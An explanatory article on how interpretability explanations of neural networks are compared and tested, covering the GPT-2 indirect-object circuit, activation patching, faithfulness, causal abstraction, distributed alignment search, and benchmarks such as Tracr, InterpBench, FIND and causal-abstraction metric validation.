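# Shared benchmarks for comparing interpretability explanations

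## What are competing interpretability explanations, and how are they tested?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by describing its internal parts. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe this work as reverse-engineering in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*. However, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already know every low-level causal fact about a network, including each multiplication it performs. They lack a description that a person can follow and that still matches what the network does.

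In interpretability research, an explanation is a claim about which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour and what those parts compute. Several methods produce explanations, and their results often disagree. One method may pick out a few dozen components, another a pattern spread over thousands of neurons, and another a three-line algorithm. Some of these disagreements are real, while others come from describing the same thing in larger or smaller units.

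### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work now concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which takes in the vector at every position and adds something to it. The vector at any point is therefore a running total of what the earlier layers have added, which researchers call the residual stream.

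Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks both write to the vector at each token position. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head forms a query at its current position, compares it with a key at each position so far, and copies over a blend of the values from the positions where query and key match best. MLP blocks work on one position at a time and pass its vector through a wide row of simple units called neurons. Some authors use "neuron" more loosely, for any single coordinate of an internal vector. After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. An activation is the value that an internal part takes on a given input.

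Many of the examples in this literature come from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers use it largely because it is tiny by present standards, with about 117 million parameters and twelve layers of twelve attention heads each. They label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so head 9.6 is number 6 in layer 9.

### One behaviour, several explanations

The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" is "Mary". The sentence mentions the subject (John) twice and the indirect object (Mary) once, and the model has to produce the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied this task, called indirect object identification (IOI), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Across 100,000 such sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The logit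 difference between the two names, which is the usual measure for the task, averaged 3.56.

GPT-2 small's measured accuracy on this task depends on how it is tested. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) let the model write its own continuation and measured 92%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%. The test sentences varied between studies, and ranking Mary above John is easier than ranking Mary above every other word in the vocabulary.

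Wang and colleagues explained the behaviour with a circuit, meaning a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out a given task. Their circuit contains 26 attention heads in seven classes, three of which carry out the main steps. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before, and where. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass this signal to the name mover heads, which then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". The name movers copy the name they attend to into the output. Induction heads and previous token heads supply the duplicate signal by another route. The remaining two classes are negative name movers, which reduce the model's preference for the right answer, and backup name movers, which take over only when the regular ones are disabled.

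The behaviour can also be explained without referring to GPT-2's attention heads, by an algorithm that a person could run on paper: list the names so far, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one left over. Mueller and colleagues wrote a somewhat more detailed algorithm for the same task, which uses a linear formula to predict the logit difference from two variables, the subject's identity and the subject's position.

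A third kind of explanation uses features. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe a long-standing view that a single neuron often helps represent several concepts, which makes a list of active neurons hard to interpret. A featurizer addresses this by rewriting a vector of activations in new coordinates meant to correspond to concepts. The popular choice is the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a very long list, without anyone specifying the concepts in advance. A feature-based explanation of IOI would identify particular entries, perhaps one that responds to repeated names, and trace their effect on the output. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* applies sparse features to GPT-2 small on IOI, focusing on the sentences the model gets wrong.

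Finally, an explanation can be written in ordinary prose. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a description of the IOI circuit by GPT-5, an OpenAI language model. The description places the name movers and S-inhibition heads roughly correctly, but it credits the original paper to Anthropic, although the researchers worked at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. It also contains a subtler error, that the S-inhibition heads "actively suppress" the logit of the subject's name. Wang and colleagues found that these heads act a step earlier, by changing what the name movers attend to. The two accounts predict different results if a researcher blocks only the route from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, though someone skimming them would probably take them for the same explanation.

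That is a difference in content, whereas the circuit and the three-line algorithm differ only in level of detail, meaning the size of the units in which an explanation is written. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example from programming. "Stochastic gradient descent" describes a learning procedure, "Adam" describes a particular version of it, and "Adam with this learning rate" is more specific still. All three can be true of the same program, so it would be odd to treat them as competing explanations.

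These two kinds of difference are easy to confuse when evidence is limited. For example, the S-inhibition heads could transmit the name "John", so that the name movers avoid that name wherever it occurs, or they could transmit a position, so that the name movers avoid whatever name is in that position. Both hypotheses predict the same output on ordinary IOI sentences. Wang and colleagues tested them on altered inputs where the two signals conflict. They found that the heads carry both signals and that the position signal is stronger, so each hypothesis alone would have been only partly right.

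### Patching and ablation

Any of these explanations could sound plausible without describing how the network works, and inspection alone can't show whether it does. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a simple network in which a probe (a classifier trained to read information from internal activations) finds information that the network doesn't use to produce its output. The standard way to test an explanation is therefore to change an internal value and observe the effect.

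The basic technique is activation patching. Researchers run the model on the Mary-and-John sentence and record the logit difference. They then run it on another sentence, such as one with three unrelated names, and store the activations. Finally, they run the first sentence again, but replace one head's output with its stored value and let the later layers recompute. If the logit difference falls sharply, that head was carrying information needed for the task. Wang and colleagues used a refinement called path patching, which sends the replaced value along chosen connections only. They found the name movers by patching the direct path from each head to the logits, which greatly reduced the logit difference for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 greatly increased it, so they called those heads negative name movers.

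Researchers can also patch in the other direction, inserting activations from the original sentence into a run on the altered sentence to see which ones restore the right answer. Removing a component that restores a behaviour doesn't necessarily break that behaviour, because another component may compensate.

An ablation replaces a component's normal signal with something else. Zero ablation uses zero, which is simple, but zero has no special meaning inside a network, and later components may depend on the average value as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy. Mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of inputs, which erases whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever the inputs share. Resampling ablation uses the component's value from a different input, as in the patching example above. *How to use and interpret activation patching*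 (2024) notes that patching between two inputs tends to disturb the model less than the cruder ablations do. The component at least takes a value that it would produce for some input.

The terminology is inconsistent. Mueller and colleagues call all of these activation patching, and use "resampling ablation" and "interchange intervention" only when the replacement values come from another input.

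The choice of replacement can decide what a test measures. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, but averaged over sentences with three different names instead of over IOI sentences. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over them would have preserved the fact of duplication, which is part of the mechanism they wanted to remove. They also averaged within each template, so that each position kept its grammatical role. With resampling, the choice of the other input matters just as much. Mueller and colleagues observe that if that input has a random name in place of one of the original names, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared several versions of activation patching and found that they could lead to different conclusions about the same model.

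Redundancy causes a separate problem. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. From that result alone, a researcher might have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

### The faithfulness ratio

To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how well the remainder performs. Faithfulness is the closeness of the match between that performance and the full network's. A common formula, which Mueller and colleagues adopt, is

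f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here N is the full network, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. The function m measures performance, usually as a logit difference.

Suppose the full network has an average logit difference of 3.5, the fully ablated network 0.5, and the circuit 2.9. Then f = (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the gap between the fully ablated network and the full one. Dividing 2.9 by 3.5 would have given 0.83, because that ratio includes the 0.5 that remains even when the whole network is ablated.

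The ratio can also exceed 1. If an IOI circuit leaves out the negative name movers, performance may rise, say to 3.8, which gives f = 1.1. Whether that is good depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues complain that researchers have used "faithfulness" to mean both finding the parts that help with a task and capturing every part that affects it, helpful or not. For the second aim, 1.1 is as much of an error as 0.9.

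Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as a difference rather than a ratio, so zero is a perfect match. Their circuit fell 0.46 short of the network's score of 3.56, keeping 87% of its performance. They then built a naive circuit with far fewer heads, leaving out the backup and negative name movers. Its faithfulness score was 0.1, so on this measure alone it did at least as well as the circuit they favored.

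Distinguishing the two circuits required another test. Suppose a network computes an answer by two identical routes, either of which is enough. A circuit containing only one route is perfectly faithful but misses half the mechanism. Ablating that route in both the circuit and the full network reveals the omission, because the circuit stops working while the network can still use the other route. Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if it keeps matching the network under every such joint ablation.

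There are too many combinations of heads to test them all, so they sampled. On random sets of heads and on whole classes of heads, the 26-head circuit matched the network well and the naive circuit did not. But a greedy search for the worst case found sets of heads for which even the 26-head circuit differed from the network by up to 3.09, nearly all of the original logit difference. The 26-head circuit is a better explanation than the naive one, but this evidence suggests it is still incomplete.

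### Causal abstraction and the carry example

A faithful circuit contains enough of the right components, but its faithfulness score does not show what those components compute. Causal abstraction is the main framework for testing claims about these computations.

A causal abstraction test begins with a high-level model, a small causal model or algorithm proposed as a description of what the network computes. An alignment map specifies which internal network values correspond to each variable of the high-level model. The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network under that map if interventions on one have the same effects as the matching interventions on the other. In practice, researchers nearly always use interchange interventions, which give a variable the value it would have had on a different input.

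Geiger, Lu and colleagues, who brought the idea to neural networks, illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, stores the sum at some location, and then adds z. With the input (1, 2, 3), the output is 6. To test the hypothesis, they run the network on (1, 2, 3) again but replace the activations at that location with those from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

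Mueller and colleagues use a more demanding case, two-digit addition. The hypothesis is that a language model adds the way children learn to at school, by adding the ones digits, carrying a one if the sum is ten or more, and then adding the tens digits and the carry. They ask whether some part of the network stores the carry.

In this example, the base input is 17 + 25. The ones digits give 7 + 5 = 12, so the answer ends in 2 and the carry is 1. The tens digits give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 42. The counterfactual input is 30 + 47. Its ones digits give 0 + 7 = 7, so the carry is 0, and the answer is 77.

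We next intervene on the high-level model by running it on 17 + 25 again with the carry set to 0, its value in the counterfactual. The last digit is still 2, because it depends only on the 7 and the 5. The tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. The hypothesis therefore predicts an output of 32, even though the correct sum is 42.

The matching intervention on the network follows the alignment map. Suppose the map assigns the carry to two features of the residual stream at the token for the second number. Researchers run the network on "30+47=", pass the residual stream vector at that token through the featurizer, and record the two features. They then run the network on "17+25=" up to the same point, overwrite only those two features with the recorded values, convert the vector back to its original coordinates, and run the remaining layers. An output of 32 counts as a match.

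If the network still answered 42 after the swap, the later layers do not get the carry from those features. An answer of 77 would suggest that the features hold the whole sum. An answer of 37 would fit features that hold both the carry and the last digit.

A single match could be luck, so researchers repeat the test over many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these tests in which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction.

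How informative an IIA score is depends on the input pairs. With randomly chosen sums, the carry is the same in both inputs about half the time, and a swap that does nothing will pass on those pairs. If the pairs are chosen so that the carry always differs, such as 17 + 75 with 11 + 71, swapping the carry should turn 92 into 82. But 82 is also the answer to 11 + 71, so swapping features that encode the whole sum would pass too. Mueller and colleagues use equal numbers of both kinds of pair, which makes it harder to score well for the wrong reason.

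Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues argue that circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and most other interpretability tools are special cases of causal abstraction. If so, explanations that use very different units at least share a common form. But even a perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which shows that a high-level model fits, doesn't rule out other models that would also fit.

### Distributed alignment search

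In the carry example, we assumed that the researcher already knew which features to swap. Early researchers searched for these features by brute force, trying one group of neurons after another. This is slow, and it assumes that each variable has its own separate set of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) replaced the search with a learning procedure called distributed alignment search (DAS).

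1. Choose a high-level model, a variable in it, and a place in the network where that variable might be stored. Decide how many dimensions the variable may take up.
2. Start with a random rotation of the activation vectors at that place.
3. Run the network on a base input and on a counterfactual input, and rotate both vectors.
4. Overwrite the chosen number of rotated coordinates in the base vector with those from the counterfactual, and leave the other coordinates alone.
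5. Rotate the vector back and let the network finish its run.
6. Compare the output with the high-level model's prediction for the same swap, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to shrink the mismatch. The network and the high-level model both stay frozen.
7. Repeat over many pairs of inputs, then measure the IIA, preferably on pairs that played no part in the training.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a rotated set of coordinates. The rotation is the featurizer.

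A toy network from the DAS paper shows why rotating helps. The network computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees: H1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2 and H2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2. The network outputs "true" when H1 + H2 exceeds 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1).

Suppose somebody proposes that H1 stores the first input. We can test this with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the counterfactual. The high-level model predicts "true" when the first input is switched to true. In the network, swapping in H1's value from the counterfactual changes H1 from −0.34 to 0.60, while H2 stays at 0.94. The sum is 1.54, so the network outputs "false" and the hypothesis fails.

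We can instead rotate the hidden vector back by 20 degrees before swapping. In these coordinates, the base is (0, 1) and the counterfactual is (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 1), and rotating this forward by 20 degrees gives H1 = 0.60 and H2 = 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, so the output is "true", as predicted. The network was computing AND in the proposed way, and the test on single neurons had wrongly rejected the hypothesis.

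DAS still leaves some choices to the researcher, including the number of dimensions, though *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a variant, Boundless DAS, that learns this number. A larger choice is the high-level model, because the researcher has to propose an algorithm before the search can start. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this order of work "what-then-where".

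Because the researcher supplies the algorithm, DAS can compare several algorithms on one network. In the DAS paper, a small network learned to judge whether two pairs of objects match in the same way. The answer is "true" if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. Three high-level models solve this task perfectly. The first computes both equalities as intermediate steps, the second computes only the left one, and the third stores only the identity of the first object and computes everything else in the final step. The best IIA was 1.00 for the first model, 0.99 for the second and 0.55 for the third, where guessing would give about 0.50. These scores are the best of three training runs and were measured on the training pairs, so they slightly overstate the method's performance, but the gap is wide. The two high-scoring models hardly compete, since the left equality is one of the first model's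 two intermediate steps.

An explanation can get a perfect score and still misdescribe what a model stores. The same researchers tested BERT, an older language model from Google, on judging whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. Using DAS, they found a part of layer 9 that appeared to store whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal", with an IIA of 1.00. They then tried to split that part further, and it divided almost perfectly into two pieces, each storing the identity of one word. The part therefore stored the two words rather than the relation between them. The same kind of split failed in the equality network, where its IIA was near 0.5.

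### Scoring a method and scoring an explanation

The equality network also shows that an IIA depends on both the explanation and the search method. The scores of 1.00 and 0.55 came from the same search method, so the difference between them reflects the explanations. But when the researchers tested the both-equalities model on the same network with the older brute-force search over groups of neurons, it reached only 0.60. The gap between 0.60 and 1.00 is therefore due to the search methods, and anyone who had run only the brute-force search would have rejected a good explanation.

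The reverse mistake is to credit a method with the success of one explanation. Wang and colleagues found their circuit through a long series of experiments tailored to each class of heads. The circuit's scores are evidence about those 26 heads, but they give little reason to expect that similar steps would work as well on another task. Scoring a method requires running it on several tasks and networks, and keeping its adjustable settings from determining the result. MIB keeps circuit size from determining the result by scoring the circuits a method produces at many sizes.

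Researchers have often compared a new interpretability method with others on only one or two tasks and models, choosing the metric and ablation themselves. Each of these choices can change which method performs best, so Mueller et al. and others have called for shared benchmarks that hold them constant.

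## What can be learned from systems whose mechanism is already known?

Holding the task, metric and ablation constant makes scores comparable, but it doesn't show whether an explanation is correct. Researchers have no known correct explanation of GPT-2 to check against. The 26-head circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) is itself a hypothesis, so a method that returns a different circuit might be wrong, or might have found something that Wang and colleagues missed. Faithfulness scores don't resolve this because, as Mueller and colleagues point out, it is hard to anticipate the best and worst scores that a circuit in a realistic network could get. Researchers can therefore rank two methods without knowing how close either one is to the correct explanation.

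If you build the system yourself, you know the correct explanation before any method runs on it, so you can count the method's right and wrong answers. Suppose the true circuit has ten connections and a method returns twelve, eight of them correct. Its precision (the share of its answers that are right) is 8/12, or 0.67, and its recall (the share of the true circuit that it found) is 8/10, or 0.8. Many methods give each connection an importance score instead of a yes or no. The usual measure for these methods is AUROC, the chance that a random connection from the true circuit gets a higher score than a random connection outside it. Guessing gives about 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

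### Programs compiled into weights

The surest way to know what a transformer computes is to set its weights by design. Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, turns a program written in RASP into the weights of a transformer that runs it. RASP is a small language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. Its elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP block does, and its select-aggregate operations average the values at selected positions, as an attention head does.

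*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The first line marks each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones, and the third averages the marks over the selected positions. For the input "x a c x", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

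Tracr compiles such a program in six steps. It draws the program as a graph with one node per operation, then lists every value each node could take, which is feasible because the vocabulary and the input length are finite. It translates each node independently into an MLP block or an attention head, and assigns these to layers so that each runs after the ones it depends on. It then gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, and writes the result as weight matrices. The compiled "x" counter has a residual stream of 14 dimensions, of which twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the fraction. Anyone testing an interpretability method on this network can look up what each dimension means.

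Trained networks are much less tidy than compiled ones, so Lindner and colleagues tried to make their compiled networks more realistic by using gradient descent to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x" counter still worked with six dimensions. A network that sorts numbers was almost always right after compression, but its layer outputs no longer matched those of the compiled original (the average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match). The original stored each number's target position as a category, with one dimension per position, while the compressed network seems to have stored it as a single quantity. Training had changed the mechanism, so the program no longer described exactly how the network computed its answers.

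### Networks trained to follow a circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 86 small transformers meant to have the realism of trained networks without that drift. It is based on 85 Tracr programs and a simplified version of the IOI circuit. For each Tracr program, the researchers set up a new transformer with more attention heads than the program needs, assigned each head of the compiled circuit to a random head in the same layer, and trained the network to use only those heads.

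The training combines three penalties. One applies when the network gives a wrong answer. Another applies when an interchange intervention on a circuit component has a different effect from the same intervention on the compiled model. An older procedure, interchange intervention training, already had these two, but Gupta and colleagues found that they aren't enough, because the spare components can still contribute to the computation. Suppose one node is meant to compute 3x + 2, and two spare nodes add x and subtract x. On an ordinary run the spare nodes cancel out, and swapping the main node's value also gives the expected result. But if x is 1 and we replace the adding node's value with the one it has when x is 4, the output changes from 5 to 8. The third penalty, which makes the training "strict", therefore applies whenever a swap in a spare component changes the output.

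Training continued until the networks passed every check of both kinds on validation data. Further tests mostly supported the intended circuits. Replacing the spare components with their average values had no effect on the output, but setting them to zero did. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the circuits may not be entirely correct, or that zero ablation may be unreliable, as many researchers believe. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten of the circuits on unseen inputs and resampled everything outside them. The circuits matched the full network's answers 97.33% to 100% of the time, though faithfulness scores sometimes favored a worse circuit over the known one. The team first had to convert InterpBench's answer key, which specifies the components in each circuit, because copying only the connections in its published graph can leave out contributions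 that those components make.

Gupta and colleagues compared five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the InterpBench networks, whose circuits are known. An earlier comparison, based largely on circuits found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, and subnetwork probing, which learns by gradient descent which components to keep. On InterpBench, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004), with a higher AUROC in about 74% of random pairings of the two methods' results. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching, performed poorly, but a refined version that averages several gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the refined version is "as good as ACDC" on these tasks, which is a little strong, since 16 networks might not be enough to reveal a modest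 difference.

### Functions with known descriptions

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) can score explanations written in prose, which Tracr and InterpBench cannot. It contains more than 2,000 functions with known descriptions. About a thousand operate on numbers and another thousand on strings of text. Many of these combine two functions, include added noise, or have corrupted values on some interval. A smaller group imitates parts of a language model by having a real one, Vicuna-13B, follow a hidden instruction such as "score how strongly this word relates to road transport" or "give the capital of this country, except for countries in Asia".

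The interpreter under test, itself a language model, can call the function on inputs of its choice but can't look inside. It then describes the function in words, in code or both. Schwettmann and colleagues ran the code against the true function. For numbers, they accepted code with a normalized squared error below 0.1, and for strings, they compared the outputs on ten test inputs. To score descriptions in words, they gave another language model the description and three input-output pairs, only one of which came from the function, and asked it to pick the match, which it would get right a third of the time by guessing.

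GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Today's models are far stronger, so that number is mainly of historical interest, but the effect of the scoring method is still instructive. On string functions, GPT-4 scored 0.23 when judged on its code and 0.82 when judged on its descriptions. The description test only requires picking one pair out of three, so a vague description can pass. A description that misses an exception can also pass, because when a relation has a corrupted region, only two of the ten test items come from that region, and someone who never noticed it could still get the other eight right.

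Schwettmann and colleagues found that the models tended to capture a function's overall behavior but miss local details, partly because of the inputs they chose to test. GPT-4 usually began with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which give no information about a function that responds to *The New York Times*. When the researchers supplied a few relevant examples at the start, GPT-4's score on functions tied to one or two concepts rose from 0.56 to 0.89.

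### Testing the metrics themselves

All three projects rely on some metric, and researchers can also use a known mechanism to test the metric itself. A sound metric should give a low error to a correct explanation and a high error to a deliberately broken one. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to more than thirty metrics on ten systems.

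Only one of the ten systems is a neural network, a Tracr transformer that ranks three numbers. The others are a gas of 128 simulated particles, a population of predators and prey, two simulations of spreading heat, a magnet, a gene network from the fly embryo, two small adding circuits, and the MOS 6502, an 8-bit processor from the 1970s. Each comes with a low-level simulation, a high-level model and an alignment map between them. The high-level model of the gas is the ideal gas law. Méloux and colleagues compared simulations of the processor at the levels of transistors, logic gates and instructions.

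They then broke each pairing in several ways. In one adding circuit they replaced exclusive-or (XOR, true when exactly one input is true) with ordinary "or", so the explanation gets 1 + 1 wrong. In another version the explanation inverts the internal carry and corrects for this later, so every final answer is still right. They compressed the gas until the ideal gas law no longer held. They linked the high-level variable for a gene to cells that don't neighbor the signaling cell. In the processor they fixed the top bit of the main register at zero, which turns a stored 200 into 72.

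The metrics fall into four families. Observational metrics compare outputs on ordinary inputs, for example by squared error. Functional metrics compare how the outputs respond when the inputs change. Information-theoretic and representational metrics test whether the system's internal states contain the information that the explanation refers to. Causal metrics measure the effects of interventions. Méloux and colleagues rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1, and required each to score at most 0.10 on a correct explanation and at least 0.15 on a broken one. They derived these cutoffs from the scores on the same systems, so other systems might need different ones.

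Many metrics were excluded because they applied to too few systems. Those that compare whole trajectories need a system that changes over time, and one that enumerates every possible input needs a small discrete system. Of the rest, several gave high errors to correct explanations, including the Sobol indices (which divide the variation in the output among the inputs) and two metrics based on the information bottleneck (which trades compression of the input against prediction of the output). Méloux and colleagues caution that they often computed the Sobol indices from too few samples, which may explain their poor result. Other metrics were usually right when they flagged an explanation as broken but missed many broken ones. The causal abstraction metrics separated correct from broken explanations best, and they applied to every system.

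### Six deliberate failures

Méloux and colleagues also built six small cases in which a wrong explanation looks right on ordinary inputs. A metric passed a case if its scores for the correct and broken versions differed significantly over 100 runs. The table shows the results for interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) and for their proposed metric, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), with and without a step that disturbs the variables an explanation leaves out.

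| Failure | The explanation's claim | What the system does | IIA | CAE without the extra step | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden resource | Starting numbers of prey and predators fix the final numbers | An omitted resource also scales the number of prey | missed | missed | caught |
| XOR leak | X sets M, M sets Y, and a and b do nothing | Y also switches on when a and b differ | missed | missed | caught |
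| Wrong intermediate | m = 3x, then z = ⅔m + 3 | m = 2x, then z = m + 3 | missed | caught | caught |
| False mediator | x sets m, and m sets y | x sets m and y separately | caught | caught | caught |
| Unreachable value | Y switches on when M is at least 1 | Y switches on when M is at least 2, but M is only ever 0 or 2 | caught | caught | caught |
| Missing link | x sets m and y separately | x sets m, and m sets y | missed | caught | caught |

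No observational, functional or information-theoretic metric succeeded consistently across the six cases. This is expected, because Méloux and colleagues designed the cases to look normal without the right intervention. The cases therefore favor the family of metrics that includes their own proposal.

The wrong intermediate shows a limit of IIA, which copies internal values from one run to another and compares only the final outputs. Take a base input of x = 1 and a counterfactual input of x = 3. In the system, the counterfactual run gives m = 6, and copying that into the base run gives z = 9. In the explanation, the counterfactual run gives m = 9, and copying that into the base run gives z = ⅔ × 9 + 3 = 9. The outputs agree for every pair of inputs, so IIA cannot detect the error. The CAE instead sets m to the same value in the system and the explanation. With m = 6, the system outputs 9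 and the explanation predicts 7, which reveals the error.

How serious this error is depends on the alignment map. Here the map is fixed, and a 6 in the system has to mean a 6 in the explanation. If a researcher could say that a stored 6 stands for 9, the explanation that is wrong under this map would be correct. In a trained network, nobody supplies the map in advance.

Two of the IIA results are puzzling. Under the usual definition, IIA should detect the missing link, because swapping m changes y in the system but not in the explanation. It should miss the unreachable value, because a value copied from an ordinary run is never 1. Méloux and colleagues report the opposite in both cases. Details of their implementation, such as how it adds noise to the variables, may be responsible, so I would put less weight on these two results than on the one for the wrong intermediate.

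### The Causal Abstraction Error

The CAE is an average of disagreements:

CAE = average over tests of D(high-level output, translated low-level output)

Here D is any measure of the difference between two outputs. In the top-down version, each test goes as follows.

1. Pick at random how many high-level variables to set, which ones, and to what values.
2. Use the alignment map to choose low-level values that correspond to them. Several may do, in which case draw one at random.
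3. In some of the tests, also overwrite the low-level variables that the explanation leaves out. True-or-false variables get random values, and continuous ones get random noise.
4. Run both models, translate the low-level output into high-level terms, and measure the difference.

The bottom-up version draws the low-level values first and then translates them into high-level values. In both versions, step 3 has no effect on the high-level model, because the explanation implies the omitted variables don't matter. If overwriting them changes the system's output, the error goes up.

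The XOR leak shows why that step is needed. According to the explanation, X sets M, M sets Y, and a and b have no effect. In the broken system, Y is 1 if M is 1 or if exactly one of a and b is 1. On ordinary runs a and b are both 0, so Y equals M, as the explanation predicts. Intervening only on X and M doesn't reveal the error. Even a standard faithfulness test can fail here, because zero ablation of everything outside the circuit sets a and b to 0, which hides the leak. Setting both to 1 hides it too. But when M is 0, a is 1 and b is 0, the system outputs 1 where the explanation predicts 0. If all three values are random and independent, M is 0 half the time and a and b differ half the time, so a quarter of such tests expose the error.

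Language models may well contain mechanisms like this. GPT-2's backup name movers, for example, are similarly easy to overlook on ordinary runs.

The evidence for disturbing omitted variables is weaker than a perfect record on ten systems might suggest. In most of the ten, the explanation omits no variables that the test could disturb, so the full CAE and the reduced version are identical. One appendix lists the gene network and the logic circuit as the only exceptions, but according to another, the logic circuit isn't one. The support comes mainly from the XOR leak and the hidden resource. However, in the unreachable-value case, the disturbance sometimes raised the error of the correct explanation, and the metric then needed more tests to distinguish it from the incorrect one.

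The gas example shows how the CAE could compare two explanations that are both roughly right. Besides the ideal gas law, Méloux and colleagues tested the Van der Waals equation, which corrects for the size of the particles and the attraction between them. When predicting pressure from volume and temperature at low density, the ideal gas law had an error of 0.023 and the Van der Waals equation 0.014. As density increased, the ideal gas law's error grew steadily, while the Van der Waals equation's error stayed below 0.05 for much longer. Both failed at high density. A physicist would expect this ranking, but the low-density differences are too small to rely on, because each figure comes from ten samples and the ideal gas law did slightly better when the task was to predict volume or temperature.

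### How many tests a rare error needs

In most of the systems, about 30 sampled interventions were enough for the CAE to distinguish the broken explanation from the correct one. The number needed elsewhere depends on how often the explanation is wrong.

Suppose it gives a wrong prediction on a fraction p of the tests, and that we draw the tests independently. A single test misses the error with probability 1 − p, so n tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this has to be no more than 0.05:

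(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.01 the right-hand side is 298.07, so we need 299 tests. Detecting an error that occurs on one test in ten takes 29 tests, and detecting one that occurs on one in a thousand takes 2,995. For small p the answer is close to 3/p. Thirty tests will reliably expose an explanation that is wrong about a tenth of the time, but will usually miss one that is wrong 1% of the time.

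Méloux and colleagues checked this kind of scaling on Tracr transformers that rank the numbers in a sequence of length ℓ, from 2 to 15. Their broken explanation is right except when the first number is the smallest, when it ranks that number highest instead of lowest. With distinct numbers in random order, this happens with probability 1/ℓ. They estimate that about 2.5ℓ tests should give a 95% chance of detection, and the number they needed grew roughly linearly with ℓ. The formula above gives 5 tests for ℓ = 2, which matches their estimate, and 44 for ℓ = 15, which is nearer 3ℓ, a minor difference. In practice, the number of tests needed depends on how rare the error is, not on how deep or wide the network is.

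However, p is the error rate among the tests we draw. In the XOR leak, p is zero until we disturb a and b, so no number of tests without that disturbance will find an error. A researcher who suspects a particular weakness can raise p by aiming tests at it.

An explanation can also score well even when testing finds a rare error. If D is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match, an explanation that errs on 1% of tests has a CAE of about 0.01, well below the 0.10 cutoff for counting as correct. Some older metrics of this kind use the largest disagreement instead of the average. Méloux and colleagues preferred the average because it is easier to estimate from samples, but the rare failure might be the one that matters for safety.

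### Do built systems resemble trained ones?

The main objection to this work is that a method could do well on artificial systems and badly on real ones. The designers largely accept it. Lindner and colleagues describe success on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Compiled networks keep every variable in its own dimensions, where a method can read it off directly. RASP also has no way to express a component that makes some next tokens more likely and others less, as the name movers in GPT-2 do. Compiled weights are evidently quite easy to read. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to turn Tracr weights back into RASP code. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs did the same job as the original.

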